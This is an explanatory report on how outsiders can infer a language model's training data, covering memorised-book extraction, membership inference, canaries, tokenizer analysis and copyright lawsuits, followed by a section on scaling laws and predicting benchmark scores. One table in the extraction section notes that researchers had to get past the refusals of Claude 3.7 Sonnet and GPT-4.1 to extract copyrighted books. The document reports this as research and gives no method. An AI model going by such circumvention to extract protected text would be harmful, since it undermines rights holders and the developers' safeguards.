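Even a good estimate of a run's compute and cost reveals almost nothing about its training text. A novelist may want to know whether a company trained on her books, and a researcher may suspect that a model has already seen the questions in a test. The training-data summaries that EU law requires seldom help, because they rarely name a source. Knowing whether a work was used can be worth a lot of money in American lawsuits, where Infobae's *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026) puts damages at $750 to $150,000 for each work.

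The best evidence that a model was trained on a text is either a long passage from it that the model reproduces almost word for word or a company record of the training data. Statistical tests on a single text are far weaker, and several early reports of success with them turned out to be wrong.

### Getting the text back out

A model has too few parameters to store all its training text, but it memorises some passages, particularly ones that occur many times in the data. Researchers can sometimes recover such a passage by giving the model the opening and letting it continue, a method called extraction. If the continuation matches the original for long enough, chance can't plausibly explain the match.

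The probability that a model produces a particular passage of 50 tokens is the product of the probabilities it gives to each one:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Late in the first phase of pretraining, K2-Horizon's flagship typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.41. At that rate, the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right is about 1 in 10¹⁹. Even at 0.90 per token, which is very high for ordinary prose, the chance is only 0.5%.

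*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this calculation to 14 downloadable models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. The team moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, it calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. It counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

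The table shows coverage for two novels at two stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, 2024) | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta, 2023) | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
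| Pythia 12B (EleutherAI, 2023) | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book so thoroughly that the team could generate a nearly perfect copy by prompting it with the first few words. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both that book and Kadrey's novel, but the method recovers almost nothing of either from Pythia, and Kadrey would have found next to nothing of his own book in any of the three. Failure to extract a book is therefore very weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data.

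Averages can also hide heavy memorisation of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but the team could extract only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages from it, a figure a company's lawyers could fairly use to call memorisation rare. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, though many had more than 10%.

Such a study also has to show that its method doesn't find memorised text where there can't be any. Cooper and colleagues ran the method on Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. The few passages it found were famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 could have learned from many other places. The team also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had collected its data. In one of these, a novel,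 the method found only the copyright notice and popular quotes. Apart from those, the most likely of some 62,000 passages had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶, far below the threshold.

After these checks, the team tested models whose developers hadn't said whether they used Books3. It extracted distinctive passages from DeepSeek V1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2, and concluded that their developers had very likely trained them on at least parts of some of the books. The method can't identify where the text came from, because the extracted passage would be the same whether the developer got the chapter from a pirate library, a fan site or a licensed e-book.

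That study relied on the probability of every token, which companies with closed models mostly withhold. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, had only the text of the answers. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright, from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue.

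They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in the right order within long, almost exact passages. A passage had to contain at least 100 matching words to count, which makes coincidence very unlikely but misses shorter memorised stretches. The results for the first *Harry Potter* book were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Did the team have to get past the model's refusals? |
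|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Claude also produced almost all of three other books, two of them in the public domain. These figures can't be used to rank the companies by how much they trained on or how much their models memorised, because the team used different settings for each model and reported each model's best run, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The team had also mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Even so, most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book.

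Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data. They claim that a whole book was there only for the four that Claude reproduced nearly in full. This caution is right, because a much-quoted novel can enter the training data in hundreds of fragments. Their result is still the strongest that an outsider can get from a closed model without the company's help.

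Whether a model can reproduce its training text may matter in court too. In the American cases against Anthropic and Meta, both judges noted that the authors who sued hadn't shown that the models could output substantial copies of their books. In a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a German court held that memorised text can infringe copyright both inside the model and in its output. OpenAI appealed.

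### Testing for a single text

Models don't memorise most of their training text, so researchers want a test for texts that a model can't recite. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic problem, which is to decide whether a given record was in a model's training data by querying the model. A record that was in the training data is called a member.

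The simplest test measures the model's loss on a text. Training lowers the loss on texts in the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was among them. But any good model has a low loss on a standard contract, and the loss on an experimental poem is high even if the developer trained on it. The tester therefore needs a rough estimate of what the loss would have been if the model hadn't been trained on the text.

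The likelihood-ratio approach supplies this by training other models for comparison, some with the text in their data and some without it:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the observed loss if the text was in the data) ÷ (probability of the observed loss if it wasn't)

Suppose the loss on an article averages 2.0 in models trained with it and 2.2 in models trained without it, and that the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model under investigation has a loss of 2.05. That value is about 2.7 times as likely if the article was in the training data as if it wasn't, which is weak evidence that it was.

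How much weight a positive result deserves depends on the test's true-positive rate, its false-positive rate and how common members are. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 of its articles to find out how many a developer trained a model on, and the developer used 100 of them. The test flags 20% of the articles that were used and 5% of those that weren't. It therefore flags 20 articles that were used and 495 that weren't, so only 3.9% of the flagged articles were in the training data. If the developer had used 5,000, the same test would flag 1,000 articles that were used and 250 that weren't, and 80% of the flagged articles would have been in the training data. The newspaper can't tell which case applies, because it doesn't know how many articles the developer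 used.

Researchers usually assess these tests under the more favourable conditions. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the standard definition, in which a coin toss decides whether the candidate comes from the training set, so half of all candidates are members. When members are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. If the newspaper's test had wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, about two thirds of the flagged articles would have been members.

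### Why the early tests seemed to work

Several early tests on language models produced good results because of how researchers chose the test texts. For members, they used documents from before the model's training cut-off, such as old Wikipedia articles. For non-members, they used documents from after it, which could not have been in the training data. The two groups therefore mentioned different events, names and dates, so a test could separate them without detecting anything about the training.

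*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) used models with public training data and compared training documents with unseen documents from the same sources. Most tests for whether a document was in the training data did barely better than guessing. The same year, Das and colleagues built classifiers that read only the documents and never queried the model, and these beat the published tests on the usual collections. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise attributes most of the apparent successes to flawed experiments.

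There is also good reason to expect a faint signal. In pretraining, a model sees most documents only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so any one of them changes the loss very little.

Stronger tests have done somewhat better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) scaled up the likelihood-ratio test LiRA, using comparison models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text, and tested models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that a test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 flags about 18% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members,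 which is slightly worse than the newspaper's test.

An outsider couldn't run this test on a frontier model. Renting the chips for Olmo 3's main run would cost about $2 million, so 100 comparison models of that modest size would cost about $200 million. The outsider would also need the rest of the training data, which the company won't disclose.

Pooling many documents is more promising. Puerto and colleagues found that tests which fail on single paragraphs can work when they combine scores across whole documents or collections. Suppose that paragraphs in the training data score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher than other paragraphs. That gap is too small to classify a single paragraph. But the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of paragraphs, so over 1,000 independent paragraphs the gap is about 3.2 standard errors, which is unlikely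 to be due to chance. Paragraphs from one newspaper aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Pooling can suggest that a developer used an archive, but it doesn't show which articles the developer used.

### The missing control group

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection that better tests can't overcome. To convince a court, the owner of a text would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when the developer hasn't used the text. Measuring that directly would require copies of the model trained in the same way but without the text, which only the developer could make.

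A substitute would be a set of texts that are just like the disputed ones but definitely weren't in the data. Such a set seldom exists for published work. Anything else the author published before the cut-off might also be in the data, and anything published later differs in date, a difference that spoiled the early studies. Unpublished drafts might work if they are close enough in style and the author has enough of them.

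*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the tests also often flag texts that closely resemble those in the training data but aren't in it. In its example, an auditor presents a positive result to a judge, and the company responds by showing that the same test flags similar texts it never trained on. This could easily happen with news, where dozens of outlets report the same speech in similar words.

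Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound: extraction, watermarks placed in the text beforehand, and canaries, which are random strings that the owner plants in the text. To solve the control problem, a publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, put one chosen at random on its website and keep the other 999 private as controls. If a model was not trained on the published string, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its loss on that string will be lower than on all the others. But the publisher has to plant the canary before the developer crawls the site, and needs access to the model's probabilities to run the test. The developer's filters may also remove the canary, and the model may not memorize a string that appears only once in its training data.

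Membership inference is still useful inside a company, where staff have both the training data and comparable text held back from training. For outsiders, a positive result is best treated as a reason to ask for documents.

### What the tokenizer and the cut-off reveal

The tokenizer file can help answer questions about the overall mix of data. It lists the pairs of tokens that its builder joined, most frequent first, so their order depends on the kinds of text in the builder's sample.

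*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) turns this into a way to estimate the proportions. In a simplified example with only English and code, suppose one pair of letters occurs 30 times per thousand words of English and 10 times per thousand words of code. A different pair occurs 10 times in English and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer joined the mainly English pair first, that pair must have been at least as frequent in the sample. With e as the share of English:

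30e + 10(1 − e) ≥ 10e + 40(1 − e), so e ≥ 0.6

One pair gives only a lower limit, but a tokenizer joins tens of thousands of pairs, which together narrow the range considerably. In tests on tokenizers whose data mix was known, the method recovered the proportions precisely. The paper estimates that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and 47% for Mistral Nemo's. It also estimates that about 60% of the data behind the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers was code.

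These figures describe the sample used to train the tokenizer, which can differ a lot from the pretraining data, as the K2 Team's Arabic-heavy sample and Olmo 3's borrowed tokenizer show. So they don't establish that 60% of GPT-3.5's training data was code. A change from one tokenizer to the next may still reflect a change in the developer's priorities.

Outsiders can also estimate when the data ends. Companies usually state a knowledge cut-off, such as June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders can check it by asking the model about events month by month and seeing when the answers get worse. A researcher with access to token probabilities can also compare the model's loss on successive versions of the same Wikipedia page to find the one it predicts best. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) used this method and found that the effective cut-off was often well before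 the stated one, because new web crawls contain a lot of old pages and deduplication misses many slightly different old copies.

An early effective cut-off doesn't prove that a company gave a false date, because people go on writing about an event for years, so any dataset contains less about the last few months it covers than about earlier ones. A test can also give a date that is too late, because a model can learn recent facts in post-training or look them up on the web. A researcher should turn off web search before testing, but even then the result can't show when pretraining ended.

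### Signs of another model's output

Developers sometimes train on text that a competitor's model wrote, and this can show in the new model's output. Soon after the release of DeepSeek-V3, users posted answers in which it called itself ChatGPT. Phrases that the competitor's model often uses are another clue. For example, the K2 Team had to remove "Good luck!" from programming tasks that GPT-OSS wrote.

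If a model identifies itself as a competitor's chatbot, that is weak evidence that its developer deliberately copied the competitor. Since late 2022 people have posted vast amounts of chatbot output online, and an ordinary web crawl will pick it up, including exchanges in which a chatbot gives its name. Developers can also remove obvious signs like this, so a model without them may still have learned from chatbot output.

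The company whose model produced the text has better evidence in its own logs. Anthropic presumably used its logs to count the 13 million exchanges that it accuses MiniMax of extracting. Logs can show that a customer asked a suspicious number of questions, but not what the customer did with the answers.

### What the lawsuits have brought out

Much of what the public knows about specific datasets comes from copyright cases in the United States, where courts can order a company to hand over internal records. These records can answer questions that no test on the model can. But they have to be read carefully, because a company may collect data that it never uses for training.

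In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library", according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. He ruled that training on books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission, but that keeping the pirated library was not. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) names the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi as the sources. Anthropic also bought and scanned print books.

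The case ended on 20 July 2026, when a different judge gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement. It covers about 482,000 works on a court-approved list. An author whose book is on the list has good evidence that Anthropic downloaded it. The list doesn't show that Anthropic trained on every title, because the company kept a general library and wouldn't necessarily use all of it for training. Anthropic may also have downloaded books that aren't on the list, since a book had to meet conditions such as copyright registration to qualify. The settlement cancelled a trial that would probably have made more of the records public, although some authors and publishers who opted out are still suing.

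**Kadrey v. Meta.** Meta won the main argument in June 2025. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Judge Vince Chhabria found its use of the books highly transformative and saw no evidence of harm to the market for them. The plaintiffs have asked for permission to appeal. Meanwhile, they are pursuing a narrower claim about BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others.

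The authors say that Meta downloaded 116.3 terabytes between 2022 and 2024, 80.6 from LibGen and 35.7 from another pirate library, Anna's Archive. That total is a poor measure of training data. As plain text, it would be enough for about 430 million books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, which has about 270,000 characters. Most of the volume must be scanned pages, images and duplicates, and nobody can convert it into tokens without knowing what Meta extracted and kept.

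The case was still in the evidence-gathering stage in late October 2026. Infobae reports that on 19 October a judge ordered Meta to name everyone who took part in the decision to obtain files from the two libraries. Meta had argued that engineering teams decided by consensus and that nobody had formally approved the choices. The order also revealed that Meta had a licence to train on content from Fox Corporation, though the price stayed secret. Meta had seven days to give the judge documents from its internal catalogue of training data. These may be the best evidence of what Meta trained on, but the judge will review them in private before deciding whether the authors can use them.

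**The New York Times v. OpenAI.** The Times and other news publishers say that OpenAI copied about 10.8 million of their articles. On 4 September 2026, both sides asked the judge to decide central questions without a trial. Their accounts of the facts barely overlap, and large parts are blacked out, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The judge had not ruled by early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A ruling isn't expected until 2027, according to AFP's report, published as NDTV's *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft*.

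OpenAI's main figure comes from an expert who found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. This is useful evidence of how often ordinary users receive copied text, but it doesn't measure how many articles OpenAI trained on or how much its models memorised. Most users never ask for an article, and OpenAI trains its models to avoid reciting text, so a model could rarely reproduce text in ordinary use and still hold long passages that a determined researcher could extract.

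The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI collected the data. OpenAI says it used data from Common Crawl, filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist and didn't bypass paywalls, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The Times cites an internal message in which a researcher told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a "hack to get around nytimes paywall". Brockman replied "ah nice", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*. This exchange doesn't by itself show that the articles were used in training. But they could have been included even with a blocklist, which removes a newspaper's own site but not copies of its articles elsewhere.

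Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports that another unsealed document contains Brockman's remark that OpenAI's models were "particularly good at predicting text of news articles", meaning that their loss on news was low. A low loss is consistent with a lot of news in the training data, but it doesn't identify any specific article the models were trained on.

In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Whether or not the accusation is true, any company that can search its training data can look up whether it used a particular article. Statistical tests are only a substitute for that access.

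Outsiders can sometimes trace a company's downloads. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, monitors BitTorrent and says it traced 47 internet addresses to Meta's corporate network. It claims they downloaded nearly 2,400 of its films between 2018 and 2025 to train video models. Meta replied that the small number of downloads over seven years looked more like private use by employees or visitors. Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk* reports that a judge let the lawsuit go ahead in June 2026. Even when an address links a download to a company's network, outsiders need the company's own records to show that the file was used to train a model.

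Lawsuits are slow, and the evidence they produce is usually about old models. The Times sued in 2023, and the downloads at issue in Kadrey took place between 2022 and 2024. None of these cases has yet produced a public account of the data used to train a 2026 flagship model.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | Access needed | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The ability to query the model; token probabilities make it much more sensitive | That a particular passage was in the training data | Misses everything the model didn't memorise; can't identify the source of the copy |
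| Membership inference on one text | Token probabilities, and comparison models for the strongest tests | A small shift in the odds that the text was in the data | Too many false positives when members are rare; unknown error rate without a proper control set |
| Membership inference on a pooled collection | Token probabilities, many documents and comparable documents known to be absent | That the developer probably used part of the collection | Differences in date or style between the two sets can produce the same result |
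| Planted canaries | Control of the text before the crawl; token probabilities afterwards | That the planted text was in the data, with a known chance of error | Filters remove the canary, or the model doesn't remember it |
| Tokenizer analysis | The tokenizer file | Shares of languages and code in the tokenizer's sample | The sample differs from the training data, or the tokenizer comes from another developer |
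| Dating the cut-off | The ability to query the model, with web search off | Roughly when the model's knowledge thins out | Old pages in new crawls make it look too early; later training can make it look too late |
| Signs of another model's output | The ability to query the model | That text from the other model was probably in the data | The text may have come from the open web; developers can filter out the signs |
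| Tracing downloads | Monitoring of a file-sharing network | That someone on a company's network obtained a file | Can't show who downloaded it, why, or whether the company trained on it |
| Court documents | A lawsuit that gets as far as disclosure, and a judge who unseals the records | Sources, quantities and internal decisions | Slow, heavily redacted and selected by the parties; possession isn't proof of training |

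## Predicting a model's abilities from its compute and data

Most people who ask how much compute a developer used, or what text it collected, are trying to find out what the model can do. To work that out from a compute figure, they have to estimate the model's loss, work out which test scores go with that loss, and judge what those scores mean for real tasks. Developers can predict the loss of their own models well. Test scores are harder to predict, and no formula connects a test score to what someone can do with the model in a laboratory or an office.

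### From compute to loss

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss of an ideal model, which still couldn't be sure of the next word because a writer could have chosen several. The terms with N and D are the extra loss from a limited number of parameters and a limited number of training tokens, respectively.

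The team tested its conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Now suppose the developer has ten times the compute. Compute is about 6ND, so an even split multiplies both N and D by the square root of ten, which gives 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

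With ten times the compute, the typical probability of the right token rises only from about 14.4% to 15.5%, but small differences in loss can accompany large differences in what a model can do.

The constants in this formula are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original paper's charts and fitted the formula again:

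L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Under this fit, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, and ten times the compute would lower it to 1.92. The original team had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The team later confirmed that its fitting software had also stopped before reaching the best fit.

The correction changes the formula's best split of compute between parameters and data. At the best split, 1% more parameters lowers the loss as much as 1% more data. With the published constants, 1% more parameters lowers Chinchilla's loss by 0.00028 and 1% more data by 0.00046, so by the formula a smaller model trained on more text would do better for the same compute. With the corrected constants, the two reductions are almost equal. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, which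 is what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70.

A compute figure alone therefore doesn't determine the loss, which also depends on how the compute is split between parameters and training tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's better split lowered the loss about half as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. Developers now often deliberately train a smaller model on more tokens than the best split for loss, since a smaller model costs less to run. Olmo 3 had about 170 training tokens per parameter, and K2-Horizon's flagship had over 650 per active parameter.

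The constants also don't transfer to another developer's data. For K2-Horizon's flagship, the original formula gives a loss of about 1.9, but the actual loss late in the first phase was 0.88, far below the formula's minimum of 1.69. The two losses aren't directly comparable, because the K2 Team's data contained a lot of synthetic text, which is probably easier to predict, and the team used a different tokenizer.

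*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) estimates the lowest possible loss at 1.86 for Wikipedia, 1.37 for Cosmopedia (a collection of synthetic textbooks) and 2.40 for RedPajama (mostly web text). The gap between Cosmopedia and RedPajama is about twenty times the gain from ten times the compute in the example above. The constants also depend on which models the researchers train, even for a single dataset. On RedPajama, one set of training runs gave 187,000 for the constant above N, and another gave 119. Very different constants can fit the same runs about equally well but give different predictions for a model with another ratio of tokens to parameters.

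Outsiders can safely take only the general shape of the curve from Chinchilla. In the corrected fit, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that better training could eliminate. To predict a model's actual loss, a developer has to fit the curve's constants to results from its own small models.

### From loss to test scores

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher. The corrected formula puts their losses only 0.03 apart, and nobody could have used it to predict the difference in scores.

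In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained much of the difficulty of predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4% and the three wrong ones 3%, 2% and 1%, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 8% but one of the wrong answers 9%. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.22 to 2.53, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a researcher would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure.

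The team measured this effect in five families of models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. That share fell to about 40% when the team measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. These models are old and small, but the arithmetic applies to any multiple-choice test.

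Averaging across questions and tests helps because some of the noise in each cancels out. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which results became much more regular when researchers combined dozens of benchmarks.

Outsiders can't train a series of models of increasing size, so they use observational scaling laws, which draw on models that other people have already trained. Ruan and colleagues took this approach in 2024, based on the idea that scores on many benchmarks mostly reflect a few underlying abilities. The largest recent study of this kind, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), covers about 7,000 post-trained models, roughly 5,000 with existing results and the rest newly tested.

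For each of six benchmarks, the team estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute stay below. This ceiling follows an S-shaped curve:

ceiling = y₀ + h/(1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute in FLOP, and y₀, h, a and b are constants fitted for each benchmark. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about what Olmo 3 used, the estimated ceilings are:

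| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | A mix of difficult reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To test whether the curves stay accurate over time, the team fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On maths, too many newer models scored above the curve.

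These results are less impressive than they look. Across all six benchmarks, the average miss was 2.2 points, but a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6. A curve can also have 98% of models below it and still be little help in predicting a particular model's score. And the team checked only amounts of compute that earlier models had covered, so the results don't show how well the curves predict larger runs.

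The difference between subjects is more useful. For models with 13 billion parameters, the ceiling on hard maths rose from 3% to 94% over the period the data covers, while the ceiling on MMLU-Pro rose only from 15% to 52%. Some of that progress came from more compute, since developers now train small models on far more text. But the comparison suggests that better training can improve a small model's maths more easily than its knowledge of facts. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for the weaker knowledge of its smaller V4 model.

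Predictions improve a lot when the forecaster has measurements from the training run itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an ordinary S-shaped scaling law. That would be accurate enough for many decisions inside a company, but outsiders can't use the method on a closed model because they don't have these measurements.

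### From test scores to real ability

Even a perfectly predicted score may be a poor measure of a model's abilities. WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons, has four options per question, so random guessing should score about 25%. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They then removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

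What remains is still a test of facts. Someone trying to make a pathogen would also need laboratory skills, materials and help when an experiment fails, and O'Brien and colleagues say that their test doesn't measure biorisk capabilities directly. A low score is more informative than a high one, since a model that doesn't know the basic facts is unlikely to help much unless the user supplies them.

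The way a tester runs a benchmark can matter as much as the model. K2-Horizon's flagship scored 84.9% on GPQA Diamond after mid-training, twice the GPQA ceiling in the table above, with only about twice the compute. This is probably mainly because the table uses results from a leaderboard that takes the model's answer directly from the probabilities of the listed options, whereas developers usually let a model reason at length first. The leaderboard also uses a broader set of questions. The table's ceiling therefore applies only to that way of testing.

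Models may also score high because their training data contained the test questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for this contamination in AIME 2025, a maths competition, by checking whether models released after the competition did better on it than expected from their scores on an older maths test. With 90 models, they found a small increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring, but a test of this size can't rule out modest contamination, and the result doesn't show whether any single model was contaminated.

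### Better training methods

The compute needed to reach a given score keeps falling as developers improve their data, architectures and training methods. If it falls by a factor of k each year, the compute needed after t years is:

C(t) = C₀/kᵗ

Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If k is 3, the same ability will take about 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. If k is 60, it will take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

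Researchers have published estimates close to both of these values. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author settles on "several times per year" and advises against trusting any particular number. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was that the required compute halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the factor was about 4 a year.

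The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It then limited the data to open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. This is an estimate of gains in how efficiently models run, which is only indirect evidence about training.

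The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at training compute directly, picking out the models that reached each level of ability with less of it than any before them. This measures how fast others catch up with an existing ability, which is easier than getting there first, partly because a developer can train on the leading model's output. The overall figure also depends on the author's subjective weights for the different levels. It is better read as a warning about how quickly the training compute needed for an ability can fall than as a measure of progress at the frontier.

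In September 2026 Magic, a company that builds coding models, claimed an even larger jump in efficiency. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) states that its base model matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's with about 50 times less compute. The run used around half as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, and Magic puts the run's cost at about $0.5 million. Magic credits dozens of changes to the architecture, the training objective, the optimizer (the software that adjusts the parameters) and the data.

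This is the company's own claim, based on its measurements of loss. Its test texts included private code, recent research papers that few people had cited, and worked solutions to private maths problems. The advantage over DeepSeek was about 48 times on code, 45 on papers and 127 on the maths solutions. Among the papers, it ranged from 21 times in mathematics to 120 in computer science. Another company's model, Kimi K3, wrote the maths solutions, so a developer that trained on a lot of similar synthetic text would do better on them.

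Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, and it had another company, Fireworks, check the results for the competing models. But readers can't check the results for Magic's own model. Magic also gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport, so a 50-fold advantage on code doesn't imply the same advantage in general. According to the same post, the gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, which one company released a year apart, was only 2.5 times. If Magic's result is correct, a low compute figure will be much weaker evidence that a model is behind the frontier.

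### Abilities added after pretraining

A pretraining figure also doesn't include whatever the developer does to the model afterwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, allows comparisons between models whose compute is known or estimated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
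|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴, pretraining only | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | The same, plus reinforcement learning | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.1–4.9 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴, pretraining only | 146.1 |

DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, and by its own figures the extra training cost about 5% as much as V3's. The extra training raised the model's score on Epoch AI's index by 6.6 points, compared with the 6 points that the best score among non-reasoning models rose in a typical year. The best score overall has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

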